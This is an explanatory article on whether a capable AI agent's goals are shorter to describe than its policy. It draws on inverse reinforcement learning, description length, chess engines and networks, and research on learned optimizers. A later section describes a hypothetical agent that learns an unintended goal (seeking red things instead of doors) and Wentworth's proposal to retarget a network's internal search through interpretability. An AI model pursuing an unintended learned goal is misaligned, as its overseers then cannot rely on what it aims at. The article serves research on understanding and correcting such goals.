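# Whether a capable agent's goals are simpler to state than its policy

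## Goals, policies and the hope of checking one without the other

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot or a person driving a car. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action in every situation it can meet. Its goal is what it is trying to achieve, which researchers write formally as a reward function or utility function that scores outcomes. A goal can be much shorter to state than a policy. "Get to the airport" is four words, but a policy that gives which way to turn at every junction in a city, in all traffic conditions, would take many volumes.

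Whether a capable agent's goals are simpler to state than its policy matters to AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced systems from doing harm. If a system's goal is short, a person who could never predict its actions might still read the goal and decide whether to trust the system. The idea that goals are simpler than policies has roots in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Researchers disagree about whether it is true of the systems that training actually produces.

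### A maze with one chosen cell

Suppose an agent in a ten-by-ten maze must reach one chosen cell, moving one step north, south, east or west at a time. Its policy assigns a direction to each of the other ninety-nine cells. Its goal, written as a reward function, gives one point for standing in the chosen cell and nothing anywhere else, so a row and column number state it completely. The agent may also have a world model, which is its information about how its surroundings respond to its actions. In this maze, that information consists of where the walls are and the fact that stepping into one leaves the agent where it was.

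The standard formal version of this picture is the Markov decision process. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

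To act on a goal, an agent needs a planner, a procedure that turns the goal and knowledge of the world into a policy. In the maze, a simple planner works backwards from the chosen cell. It writes 0 in that cell, 1 in every cell one open step away, 2 in every unmarked cell one step from those, and so on until each reachable cell has a number. Then it draws an arrow in each cell towards a neighbour with a lower number. The same procedure draws a different set of arrows for each target cell.

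Two agents can have arrows that agree in every cell but produce them differently. One stores the target's coordinates in one place and its map in another, and runs the backward count before it moves. The other has only the arrows, which it learned one at a time in training. Nobody watching them in this maze could tell them apart. The first is called a factored agent because it stores its goal apart from its planner, so an engineer could change either without touching the other. Overwriting the two coordinates sends it to a new destination, an operation called retargeting. To redirect the second agent, the engineer would have to redraw its arrows. If a corridor is blocked, the factored agent needs only a corrected map, while the other keeps walking into the new wall. Arora and Doshi, following Stuart Russell, make the general point that a slight change in the environment can make a learned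 policy useless but leave the reward function as good as before.

So "it goes to row seven, column three" briefly and accurately describes how both agents behave, but only one agent has a part that corresponds to this description.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

An onlooker can solve a ten-by-ten maze herself, so she can predict the agent's steps as well as its destination. In chess, she usually cannot predict the agent's moves. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 (programs now play much better on much less computing power, according to Arbital's *Deep Blue*). If a weak player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, he could make those moves himself and play as well as Deep Blue. He plays far worse, so he cannot predict its moves.

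This argument appears in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, one of several reference articles based mainly on the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who described how hard it is for writers to portray intelligences greater than their own. It applies only where perfect play is infeasible. It does not apply to noughts and crosses, for example, because anyone can learn the best reply to every move, so no program can outplay a careful child.

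The weak player still knows that Deep Blue will try to win, and he can be confident that it will beat him. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind, in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of where they will lead as the program gets stronger. The article presents this as a reply to the idea that people can know nothing about minds better than their own. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) has a more pessimistic emphasis and counts unpredictability among the impossibility results of AI safety.

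A confident forecast that Deep Blue will win is more than a vague summary of forecasts about its moves, because knowing what it aims at tells you something that move-by-move probabilities leave out. Yudkowsky argues this with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves by lottery, using exactly the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue in the same position. You therefore have the same expectations about each player's next move, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. You also react differently when they surprise you. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it saw something you missed, and you become less hopeful of winning. If RandomBlue does so, you become more hopeful, because you conclude that the lottery has picked a bad move.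 This difference could not arise for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, because she could follow every line of play to its end.

A reader commenting under the Arbital article on Vinge's Principle objected that anyone could, in principle, predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. That is correct, because the program is a complete statement of the policy. The difficulty is that a weak player doesn't have time to run it by hand, and a person who has all of a system's code may have the same problem.

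In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. Yudkowsky cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he can predict where it will end up, and his prediction would be the same if the friend's house were in another district. He says this requires him to believe that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city well enough. These beliefs concern a goal, a planner and a world model, and the passenger needs no details of the planner or the world model beyond their being adequate.

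Readers of the essay doubted that the situation was so remarkable. One wrote that a ball in a pinball machine also takes an unpredictable path to a predictable end, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another answered that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out that the ball reaches the bottom, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to work out that he wins. One commenter's example of a thermostat is harder to dismiss. If it is set to 20 degrees, you can forecast the room's temperature for months without being able to say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The commenter concluded that every control system works this way and that there is no mystery in it. He seems to be right, and his example makes the situation less remarkable, because steady outcomes from varying actions are a sign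 that something is steering, and a very simple device can steer. Such outcomes also don't show how the steering works inside. A thermostat happens to have a dial where anyone can read its target and change it, but whether capable agents have anything similar is an open question.

### What the hope needs

The hope is that a capable agent's behaviour, though too complex for a person to predict case by case, serves a short goal. A person could then inspect the goal instead of the behaviour and, if the goal is a good one, leave the details to the agent's competence. Arbital makes part of this argument. Where a compact description fits the consequences of an agent's past actions, an observer might infer that this consequence is a goal and expect the agent to keep bringing it about, without being able to predict its next action.

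The plan has three separate requirements: a short goal must exist, someone must be able to find it, and that person must be able to judge it.

The agent with memorised arrows fails the existence condition because no part of it stores a target. "It heads for row seven, column three" describes its walks well, but once the walls move, that description doesn't predict where the arrows lead.

An agent can have a short goal that nobody can find. It might store its target as a pattern among millions of numbers that no one knows how to read. Watching it may not help either, because different goals can produce the same behaviour. If the target has always been the north-east corner of a ten-by-ten maze, the agent's steps fit "row one, column ten" and "as far north-east as possible" equally well. Only a larger maze would distinguish them.

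An agent can be hard to judge even when its goal is visible. A goal given as two grid coordinates is easy to read, but it tells a reader little unless she knows what is in that cell. A goal also covers only the outcomes it scores. If a friend is driving someone to the airport, the passenger can infer from the friend's goal that he will get there, but not that the friend will stop at red lights.

Deep Blue is an easier case than a trained neural network, because its programmers chose the criterion by which it picked moves, knew where in the program that criterion sat, and understood what winning at chess involves. Nobody writes a goal into a trained network in that way. The people who train it choose a reward or a set of examples, and then have to discover what the finished network aims at, if it aims at anything.

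### Where the claim of succinctness comes from

The idea that an agent's goals are simpler to state than its policy comes from engineering. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. They called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). Abbeel and Ng repeat the phrase in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and add that the reward function is also more succinct than the value function, which gives the total reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. They write that the field of reinforcement learning "is founded on the presupposition" that these claims are true. They neither prove nor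 measure this, but give it as their reason for trying to learn an expert's reward function, when most earlier work had copied the expert's actions directly. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) still label it a presupposition.

Abbeel and Ng cite some support for the idea that goals are simpler to state than policies. Researchers on human and animal movement had found that simple reward functions, usually built by hand, often suffice to explain complicated behaviour; one accounts for limb movements in primates by supposing that they minimise jerk. But Abbeel and Ng's main example, driving well on a motorway, has a goal that is hard to state. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane, and Abbeel and Ng say that, although they can drive, they could not confidently write down the reward function for doing it well.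 They add in a footnote that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", and that the practical difficulty is to express it as a function of the states a learning algorithm works with, which may take a much longer description.

Their method shows what the presupposition can buy. They describe each state by k features, such as whether the car has just hit another or is in the middle lane, and assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w. The value of a policy is then w · μ, where μ lists how much of each feature the policy can expect to accumulate, with later amounts discounted. The algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert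 a margin above a small number ε. The number of demonstrations that suffices is

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ),

where γ is the discount factor and δ the tolerated chance of failure. The bound contains the number of features, and the number of states is absent from it. Ge, in course slides also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draws the moral: the demonstrations needed do not depend on how complex the expert's policy is. The slides call that policy "typically very complex" and the reward "often fairly succinct".

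This is a real advantage, though much of the shortness came from the designers' choices. In one set of experiments, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells, so a policy needed an entry for each of 16,384 cells. The reward needed only 64 weights, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. But Abbeel and Ng had chosen the blocks, and they generated the rewards so that about nine in ten weights would be zero. The experiment illustrates what follows if rewards are sparse in known features, though it was not meant to test whether they are.

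The method also doesn't have to find the expert's goal. If a learner's μ lies within ε of the expert's, the two policies score within ε of each other under any permitted weights, so the learner can perform nearly as well as the expert with the wrong reward function. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that they may never recover the true one. This hardly matters to an engineer who wants a car that drives well, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know what a system's goal is, because good performance doesn't guarantee that the reward behind it is the right one.

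Ng, Russell and Abbeel were discussing the best way to define a task, but the hope of checking an agent's goals without its policy depends on what the agent contains. A reward function can be an excellent definition of a task for an agent that contains no such function, as the memorised arrows show. There are three competing views of what capable trained systems contain. One is that the pressure to succeed at many tasks favours a short goal joined to a general-purpose search, a planner that accepts any goal from a wide class and returns a plan that serves it. Sceptics reply that training builds up heuristics, learned shortcuts that give good actions without working out all the consequences, and that no separate goal ever forms. Others think that goals do separate from the rest of the system and grow simpler, but only by degrees.

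## How much shorter a goal is than a policy, and by which measure

Abbeel and Ng called the reward function more "succinct" than the policy. Testing such a claim requires writing both in the same form, usually as a computer program. An object's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity (K), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a full description of it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a small K, because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record can print it.

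K depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that someone could design a language in which a favourite object has the program "0" and every rival needs an extremely long one. An object's K in one language differs from its K in another by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two. That constant is the same for every object but can be arbitrarily large, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe the choice of a reasonable language as a long-standing open problem. In practice, K supports only comparisons with a wide gap. If the translator takes 5,000 bits, changing the language won't reverse a difference of two million bits, but it could reverse one between 7 bits and 200.

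Also, no general method can compute K. A program that prints an object proves that the object's K is at most the program's length, but no method can always determine whether a shorter program exists.

### What a short goal implies about the policy

Suppose that a planner really does produce an agent's policy from a goal and a world model. Then one way to write a program for the policy is to take the shortest programs for those three parts and add an instruction to run the planner on the other two. So

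K(policy) ≤ K(planner) + K(world model) + K(goal) + c,

where the constant c covers the instruction and the markers that separate the parts.

If a short planner can work out a policy from a short goal and a short description of the world, then the policy has a short description too, which is a problem for the idea that goals are simpler than policies. The policy looks long only if it is written as a table with an entry for every situation, or as a program that has to answer quickly. For example, a table of directions to the airport from every starting point would fill many volumes, but a street map, the airport's address and a route-finding program could replace it.

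The inequality also implies that the goal can be shorter than the policy by at most K(planner) + K(world model) + c. Any length a planned policy has beyond that of its goal is therefore information about how to plan or about the world.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the same step in the other direction. They treat the world as fixed, so their planners need only a reward function as input. Applying a planner to a reward function is a simple operation, so a description of both can't be much shorter than a description of the policy they produce, though it may show that one of the two is short. Their paper still repeats Abbeel and Ng's claim and adds that it holds "especially in planning tasks". If the planner and the world are simple, that claim can be true when length is measured by the size of tables, but not when it is measured by K.

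Neither condition is guaranteed. For example, a planner that reproduces a person's behaviour has to include all of that person's biases and lapses, and may be far longer than a route-finder.

### The maze in bits

In the ten-by-ten maze, recording one of four moves takes two bits, so a policy table for all hundred cells takes 200 bits (the target cell gets a dummy entry). Naming the target takes 7 bits, which can distinguish up to 128 cells. A wall could stand in any of 180 places between neighbouring cells, so a map of the walls takes 180 bits. Suppose the planner, which counts backwards from the target, takes 1,000 bits. The factored agent then needs 1,187 bits to do what the table does in 200.

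When the agent needs policies for several targets, each new target adds 200 bits to the tables but only 7 to the factored form, so the factored form becomes shorter once there are seven targets.

| Maze and number of targets | Policy tables (bits) | Planner, walls and targets (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10, one target | 200 | 1,187 |
| 10 by 10, six targets | 1,200 | 1,222 |
| 10 by 10, seven targets | 1,400 | 1,229 |
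| 1,000 by 1,000, one target | 2,000,000 | 1,999,020 |
| 1,000 by 1,000, two targets | 4,000,000 | 1,999,040 |

In the maze of a million cells, the factored form is slightly shorter than the policy table even for one target. The wall map takes up 1,998,000 of the factored form's 1,999,020 bits, the planner 1,000 and the goal 20. The goal is a hundred thousand times shorter than the policy table, but nearly all of that difference is information about the world.

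These encodings are uncompressed, so their lengths are upper limits on K. If the large maze has no inner walls, a line of code can replace the map, and a line or two can replace the policy table, because "move to the target's row, then along it" is a complete policy. But if a maze has exactly one route between any two cells, the arrows that lead to the target run along every open passage. You can redraw all the walls from those arrows, so a program for the arrows can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the map.

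An agent that can see the walls does not have to store them, but its policy has to cover every layout it might meet. With 180 possible walls there are 2^180 layouts, or about 1.5 × 10^54, and a table for a single target would take about 3 × 10^56 bits. The planner and the target still take 1,007 bits. This comparison favours the factored form more than any other, but the policy's own description length is now also about 1,007 bits, because the planner and target together are a program that computes the policy. This does not settle whether training would find that program.

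### Goals as long as the policy, or longer

The inequality doesn't imply that goals are short. Given any policy, Armstrong and Mindermann construct a reward function that gives 1 for the action the policy prescribes and 0 for every other action, so following the policy maximizes reward. A program for this reward function only has to run the policy and compare the result with the action taken, so it is longer than the policy's program by a small constant.

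It follows that every agent has some goal about as short as its policy. That includes the agent that memorised its arrows and stores no target at all. "Its goal is no more complex than its policy" is therefore true of everything, and a claim worth arguing about has to be that the goal is much shorter. (Rewards of this kind also cause trouble for anyone who tries to infer a goal from behaviour.)

A reward of zero everywhere is shorter still, but every policy is optimal for it, so the planner has to specify all the agent's choices. The bits saved on the goal are added to the planner.

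One response is to allow only goals that score places, not moves. This rules out some policies. Suppose an agent walks clockwise forever around a walled-in block of four cells, A, B, C and D. From either A or C it can step to B or D, and it goes to B from A and to D from C. If this is its uniquely best policy, B must be worth more to it than D, and D must also be worth more than B, so no scores for the four cells can produce this policy. But the restriction is easy to get around. If the description of a state includes the agent's last move, a score for states can reward moves again, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that a state can encode the agent's whole history.

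A goal can also be much longer than the best policy for it. Suppose a straight corridor of 100 cells runs from south to north, and each cell scores higher than the one before it by an irregular amount that takes 20 bits to write down. The full list of scores takes about 2,000 bits, but the best policy is to go north from every cell. The goal "get as far north as possible" would produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't detect the irregular amounts. They would matter if the agent had to choose between staying where it was and a gamble on landing in one of two other cells. Simple behaviour in a simple environment is therefore weak evidence of a simple goal.

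### Adding the running time

Running time does not enter into K at all. A program that would take longer than the age of the universe counts the same as an instant one of equal length. A measure that derives from the work of the computer scientist Leonid Levin, written Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time:

Kt = the smallest value, over all programs that produce the object, of length + log₂(running time).

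Each doubling of the time adds one bit. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this measure to a planner and a reward function by adding their lengths to the logarithm of the time the planner takes to run on that reward. They also consider KT, which penalizes time more heavily by adding the time itself instead of its logarithm. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) similarly assigns lower probability to results that take longer to compute.

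The choice between these measures can reverse the result in the small maze. Suppose the backward count takes 1,000 steps for each target and looking up an arrow takes almost none. Levin's measure adds only about 10 bits for the first target and little more for the next few, so the factored form still becomes shorter at the seventh. Under the harsher measure, each new target adds 1,007 to the factored form and 200 to the tables, so the tables have the lower total however many targets there are. No theorem settles how many bits of memory a step of computation is worth. That depends on the machine and how quickly it has to act.

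Even by Levin's measure, a perfect chess policy is short. A program could in principle choose its move by following every possible game to the end. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 such games. If each took one step, the measure would add only about 400 bits to the program's length for running time, although no computer could finish the work. To make the policy long, a measure has to give running time much more weight or set a fixed limit on it. A neural network that computes each move in a fixed number of layers has such a limit.

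Counting time doesn't remove rewards for following a policy either. A planner that tests each available action against such a reward has to run the policy once per action, or four times in the maze, which adds 2 bits under Levin's measure. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid these extra bits with a planner that detects when a reward program has been built from a policy and then runs the policy once.

### Chess as a search, a table and a network

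In chess, the rules and an exhaustive search fit into a few kilobytes of code. The goal takes up one line, which ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. The search would play perfectly if it could finish, but it is far too slow, so people have built longer versions of the policy that run faster.

The nearest thing to a policy table is a chess endgame tablebase, which stores the result of perfect play for every position with a small number of pieces. Programs build these tables by working backwards from checkmate. In August 2018, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for seven pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, an announcement by revoof on the chess site Lichess, reports that the set covers 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position.

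Generating the tables took five months, on machines that included one with 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The program that generated them is much smaller than the tables, and their description length can't be much more than the program's. Storing the full tables takes terabytes, but it saves players from waiting five months for an answer.

The tables also show how a small change in a goal can change much larger parts of a policy. Guo and de Man's tables lead to the fastest winning capture, pawn move or mate, rather than the fastest checkmate, because this aim is safer under the rule that fifty moves without a capture or pawn move make a draw. Switching between these aims changes a few words of the goal, but it changes the best move in many positions and requires computing the tables again.

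Going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by about ninety without changing the rules. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece tablebase, released in 2025, that takes up 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes). The tablebase covers around 1.3 per cent of the legal eight-piece positions, and Lichess says it does not expect the full set soon. At 0.35 bits per position, the full set would take about 1.7 petabytes, and it would still not cover the start of a game, when there are 32 pieces on the board.

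A neural network can hold an imperfect policy for the whole game in much less space. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took ten million games from Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained networks to predict these estimates. To play, a network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without looking further ahead. The largest network had 270 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about half a gigabyte, less than a thirty-thousandth the size of the seven-piece tables.

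Memorising positions could not have been enough, because almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. Stockfish did the search before the network was trained, when it made its estimates, and the network's parameters store an approximation of them.

In fast games against people on Lichess, the network reached an Elo rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues described as grandmaster level. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent scores about 64 per cent on average. Against other programs, the network's rating was 2299, compared with 2713 for Stockfish under the time limit used for the training data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be closely comparable, and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively than people do.

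The network also had trouble finishing games. It saw only the current position, so it could not tell when a move would repeat an earlier position and allow a draw. It scored a mate in three and a mate in five equally highly, and could switch between winning plans without completing either. Ruoss and colleagues therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever the network scored all of them above 99 per cent and Stockfish agreed, so the play behind the network's ratings was not entirely free of search.

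The inequality can mislead when applied to this network. "Win at chess" describes the network's aim well, and the perfect policy for that goal has a short program. But the network's policy differs slightly from the perfect one, and a short planner applied to the goal of winning would not reproduce its mistakes. The shortest program for the network's actual policy could be tens of thousands of times longer than the rules of chess plus a search.

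Later networks have overtaken it. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network of 191 million parameters on games that the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself with search. When the network chose its move in a single pass, it rated 2374, compared with 2299 for the older network on the same scale, and used about a fifty-sixth of the computation per move. When it scored the position after each legal move instead, it reached 2466. Part of the improvement came from a design suited to the geometry of the board. In tests on smaller networks, this design matched a plainer one while using about 60 per cent as many parameters. The knowledge that people build into a network's design is also part of its description, and a parameter count leaves it out.

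Adding parameters does not always make a network stronger. *CHSM8* (2026) includes a new test of the three networks that Ruoss and colleagues trained. The network with 9 million parameters rated 2403, the one with 136 million 2584, and the one with 270 million 2505. In the original tests, strength had risen steadily with size. On the newer figures, the smallest network is only about 100 points weaker than the largest, though it is one-thirtieth as long, counted in parameters.

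The strength of these networks by human standards remains uncertain. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer the word "master" to "grandmaster", because the evidence from games against people comes almost entirely from fast online play and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls. They further trained the released Leela version of the *Chessformer* network through self-play without search. The best version gained about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8.

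Their tests also show where a fixed amount of computation is not enough. Before the extra training, the network solved 99.9 per cent of puzzles with a forced mate in one move, 92.6 per cent with a mate in three and 58.0 per cent with a mate in five. A search program that follows every line to the required depth would solve them all, and although it would need more time for five moves than for one, its code would be no longer.

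*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) measures this trade-off between time and length more directly. One network had a rating of 1,658 when it chose moves without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Those searches took an estimated five seconds or less per move on a consumer graphics card. Each increase in search helped less than the one before, and the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the first, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, over 1,200 points more than the larger network without search.

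The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, which are not comparable with Lichess ratings. Besides the rules of chess and a search, each program has a trained network to judge positions, because it cannot follow every line to the end in the seconds or minutes it has for a move.

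## The case for a short goal and a general search

Programmers wrote the searches in Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, but training might also produce a search inside a neural network that nobody designed to have one. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues asked when this would be likely. People who expect capable systems to have short goals still start from their answer.

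Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The objective is a goal, and the search is a planner. Behaviour alone doesn't make something an optimizer: a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. The maze agent that counts backwards from a stored target is an optimizer and the one with memorised arrows is not, even where they take the same steps. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer, meaning one produced by training, a "mesa-optimizer".

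### Search as a compressed policy

The compression argument concerns tasks that need a complex policy. Training tends to favour simple solutions, so it favours compact ways of encoding that policy. One is a search with an objective, because the network then has to encode only how to find good actions, not the actions themselves. It needs to store even less if it can work out which features of its surroundings matter while it is running.

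Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on a single maze. It receives the maze as input and must output a route from start to finish. It could memorise every turn or contain a general method for solving mazes. If the maze is long enough, the general method is shorter than the list of turns, so strong pressure towards short programs could produce a network that solves all mazes although it was trained on only one.

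A planner is shorter than a written-out route only if the route is long enough, as the maze figures given earlier show. At two bits per step, a route through a ten-by-ten maze takes at most 198 bits, far less than a 1,000-bit planner. In a thousand-by-thousand maze, a route between opposite corners has at least 1,998 steps and so takes at least 3,996 bits. The planner is shorter than that, but only because it can read the walls and the finish from its input.

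The argument also depends on training favouring compactness. Hubinger and colleagues point to explicit penalties on a network's parameters, designs in which different parts of a network share parameters, and evidence that networks tend to fit simple functions even without a penalty. A network's limited size also favours compactness, since capacity not used for one skill is available for another.

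Alignment researcher John Wentworth gives another reason to expect general search in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). A policy that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to take any value, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. For example, suppose a network has 1,000 parameters that can each be 0 or 1. A policy that fixes 100 of them has 2^900 settings, which is 2^100 times as many as a policy that fixes 200.

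### Why variety favours search

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument concerns the variety of situations an agent meets. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the options under consideration, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can do this optimization in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it while running by searching for a response to its current situation.

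Suppose there are N situations and each needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend in total, and it costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of search in each situation. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning, which training has to divide among all N situations. The network can apply its search in full to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore receives

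(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this largest. Wherever the budget allows, that is the point at which one more bit of search would cost N bits to build. The more situations there are, the more it pays to spend on search.

The table works this out for invented values, P = 10,000 and f(x) = 10x².

| Situations (N) | Search per situation (bits) | Tuning per situation (bits) | Total (bits) | Total without search (bits) |
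|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 400 | 20 | 15 | 35 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten situations, search adds almost nothing. With a thousand, it does all the work.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. A chess player who learns to keep her king safe can apply this in almost every game, so a little tuning may improve play in thousands of positions. If situations have that much in common, the effective N is much smaller than the number of situations, and the case for search is weaker.

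Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an illustration. Evolution shapes a plant's responses directly, and selection is spread over every condition the plant might meet, so those responses stay simple. An animal with a nervous system can work out a response on the spot, and people can do so in surroundings that none of their ancestors saw. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a system that has to predict people, who often plan, may need machinery for reasoning about plans, and could reuse it to make its own plans.

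### What could stop training from finding a search

The same paper gives several reasons why a search might not appear, one of which is running time. A penalty on description length favours learned optimizers, but a penalty on running time favours heuristics that are worked out during training and stored. Developers of most systems in 2019 used far more computing to train a model than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that this made a network of finely tuned heuristics more likely. They also conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer. A network with memory faces less of this pressure because it can continue a computation from one step to the next.

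They expected chess to be an exception, and thought a plain network trained to play it well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues have since trained a network that plays strongly in a single pass. That rules out a long search, although the network could still be running a short one in its layers.

Another obstacle is that training improves a network by small changes, each of which has to help, and half a search may be useless. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) roughly estimated that if a solution has 1,000 parts and does nothing until all of them are in place, the number of training steps needed to find it grows like e^(1000c), where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn the solution in useful chunks of at most 50 parts, the number grows like e^(50c). The commenter had not worked this out properly or tested it, but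 it exposes a gap in the counting argument, because training may not find a compact policy even if an enormous number of parameter settings produce it. Search may be fairly easy to learn in chunks, though, since looking one move ahead is useful and looking two moves ahead is more useful still.

Even if training produces a search, its goal may not be replaceable. A chess program could search for winning positions and have the aim of winning built into every part of the search. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect a search that has an objective, but changing an agent's goal while leaving the rest alone requires a search that would work with a different objective.

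### A planner defined by what goes in and what comes out

Wentworth argues that trained systems will tend to have a general-purpose search. He defines it only by its input, a problem or goal, and its output, a plan. It need not handle every possible problem, which would be infeasible. Gathering information, updating a world model and carrying out the plan are separate abilities.

His evidence that such a thing can exist is that people have it. Over a couple of years of organising work, a man known as Benito had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, build a prototype of an office, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. Benito did most of these tasks only once, so he can't have learned a separate set of habits for each.

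The definition doesn't specify how the planner works, so the planner need not list possible plans and test each one. Wentworth wrote the post partly because readers took "search" to mean exactly that. On that reading, Ivan Vendrov concluded that search uses too much computing to survive training. People rarely plan that way. Someone who needs groceries looks for a free hour, picks whichever shop is nearest to where she will be, and leaves the exact route for later. Her free time is the tightest constraint, so considering it first rules out most plans at once.

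Problem relaxation is a general method for producing heuristics. The planner drops some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide its work on the full problem. In a maze, it can ignore the walls. The shortest route from each cell to the goal is then a straight line, and the planner can use the lengths of these lines to decide which cells to explore first.

Suppose the target is in row seven, column three, and the agent is in row two, column nine. The straight-line distance is √(5² + 6²), or about 7.8 cells. An agent that moves only north, south, east and west would need 5 + 6 = 11 steps if there were no walls. A*, a standard path-finding method, adds an estimate like this to the number of steps already taken and extends whichever partial route has the lowest total. Walls can't shorten a route, so the estimate is never too high and A* finds the shortest route.

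The planner calculates its heuristic, the distance to the target, from the target's coordinates, so nobody has to design a new heuristic when the target moves.

Wentworth generalizes from such cases, arguing that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance helps in planning a drive between almost any two towns, but not in moderating a debate. Finding a free slot first helps a busy person plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema, but would be less useful to someone with plenty of time.

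He gives two explanations. First, many constraints are the same whatever the goal, including the laws of physics, legal rules, and limited time and money, and the same few tend to get in the way. Second, distant parts of the world affect each other mainly through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the remaining detail, so controlling those quantities is useful for many goals. A planner can also save time, whatever its final goal, by storing solutions to problems that keep coming up.

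None of this rules out heuristics that suit only one goal. Wentworth's examples show that reusable heuristics exist, and problem relaxation shows that a planner can produce new ones. Neither shows how much of a trained system's skill would come from either kind of heuristic.

### Why solving subproblems calls for a replaceable goal

Planners often split a problem into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner can look for a route to Sacramento and then for one from Sacramento to Seattle. Both are route-finding problems, so the planner can run the same procedure on each with different endpoints. A planner with Seattle built in as its destination would need separate machinery for each leg.

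Wentworth concludes that pressure towards compactness favours a planner that accepts new goals over one with a fixed goal. This is his main addition to the 2019 argument. The conclusion applies even to an agent whose single final goal never changes, because that agent still has to pursue thousands of smaller goals.

### Just Retarget the Search

If a trained system has such a planner, an engineer might be able to give it a different goal. This could help when training has produced a goal that nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red things would skilfully go to the wrong place.

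Wentworth's remedy, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), is to "Just Retarget the Search". It relies on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept of whatever people want it to aim at.
2. Find its general-purpose search.
3. Rewire the search, or set its input, so that it works towards that concept.

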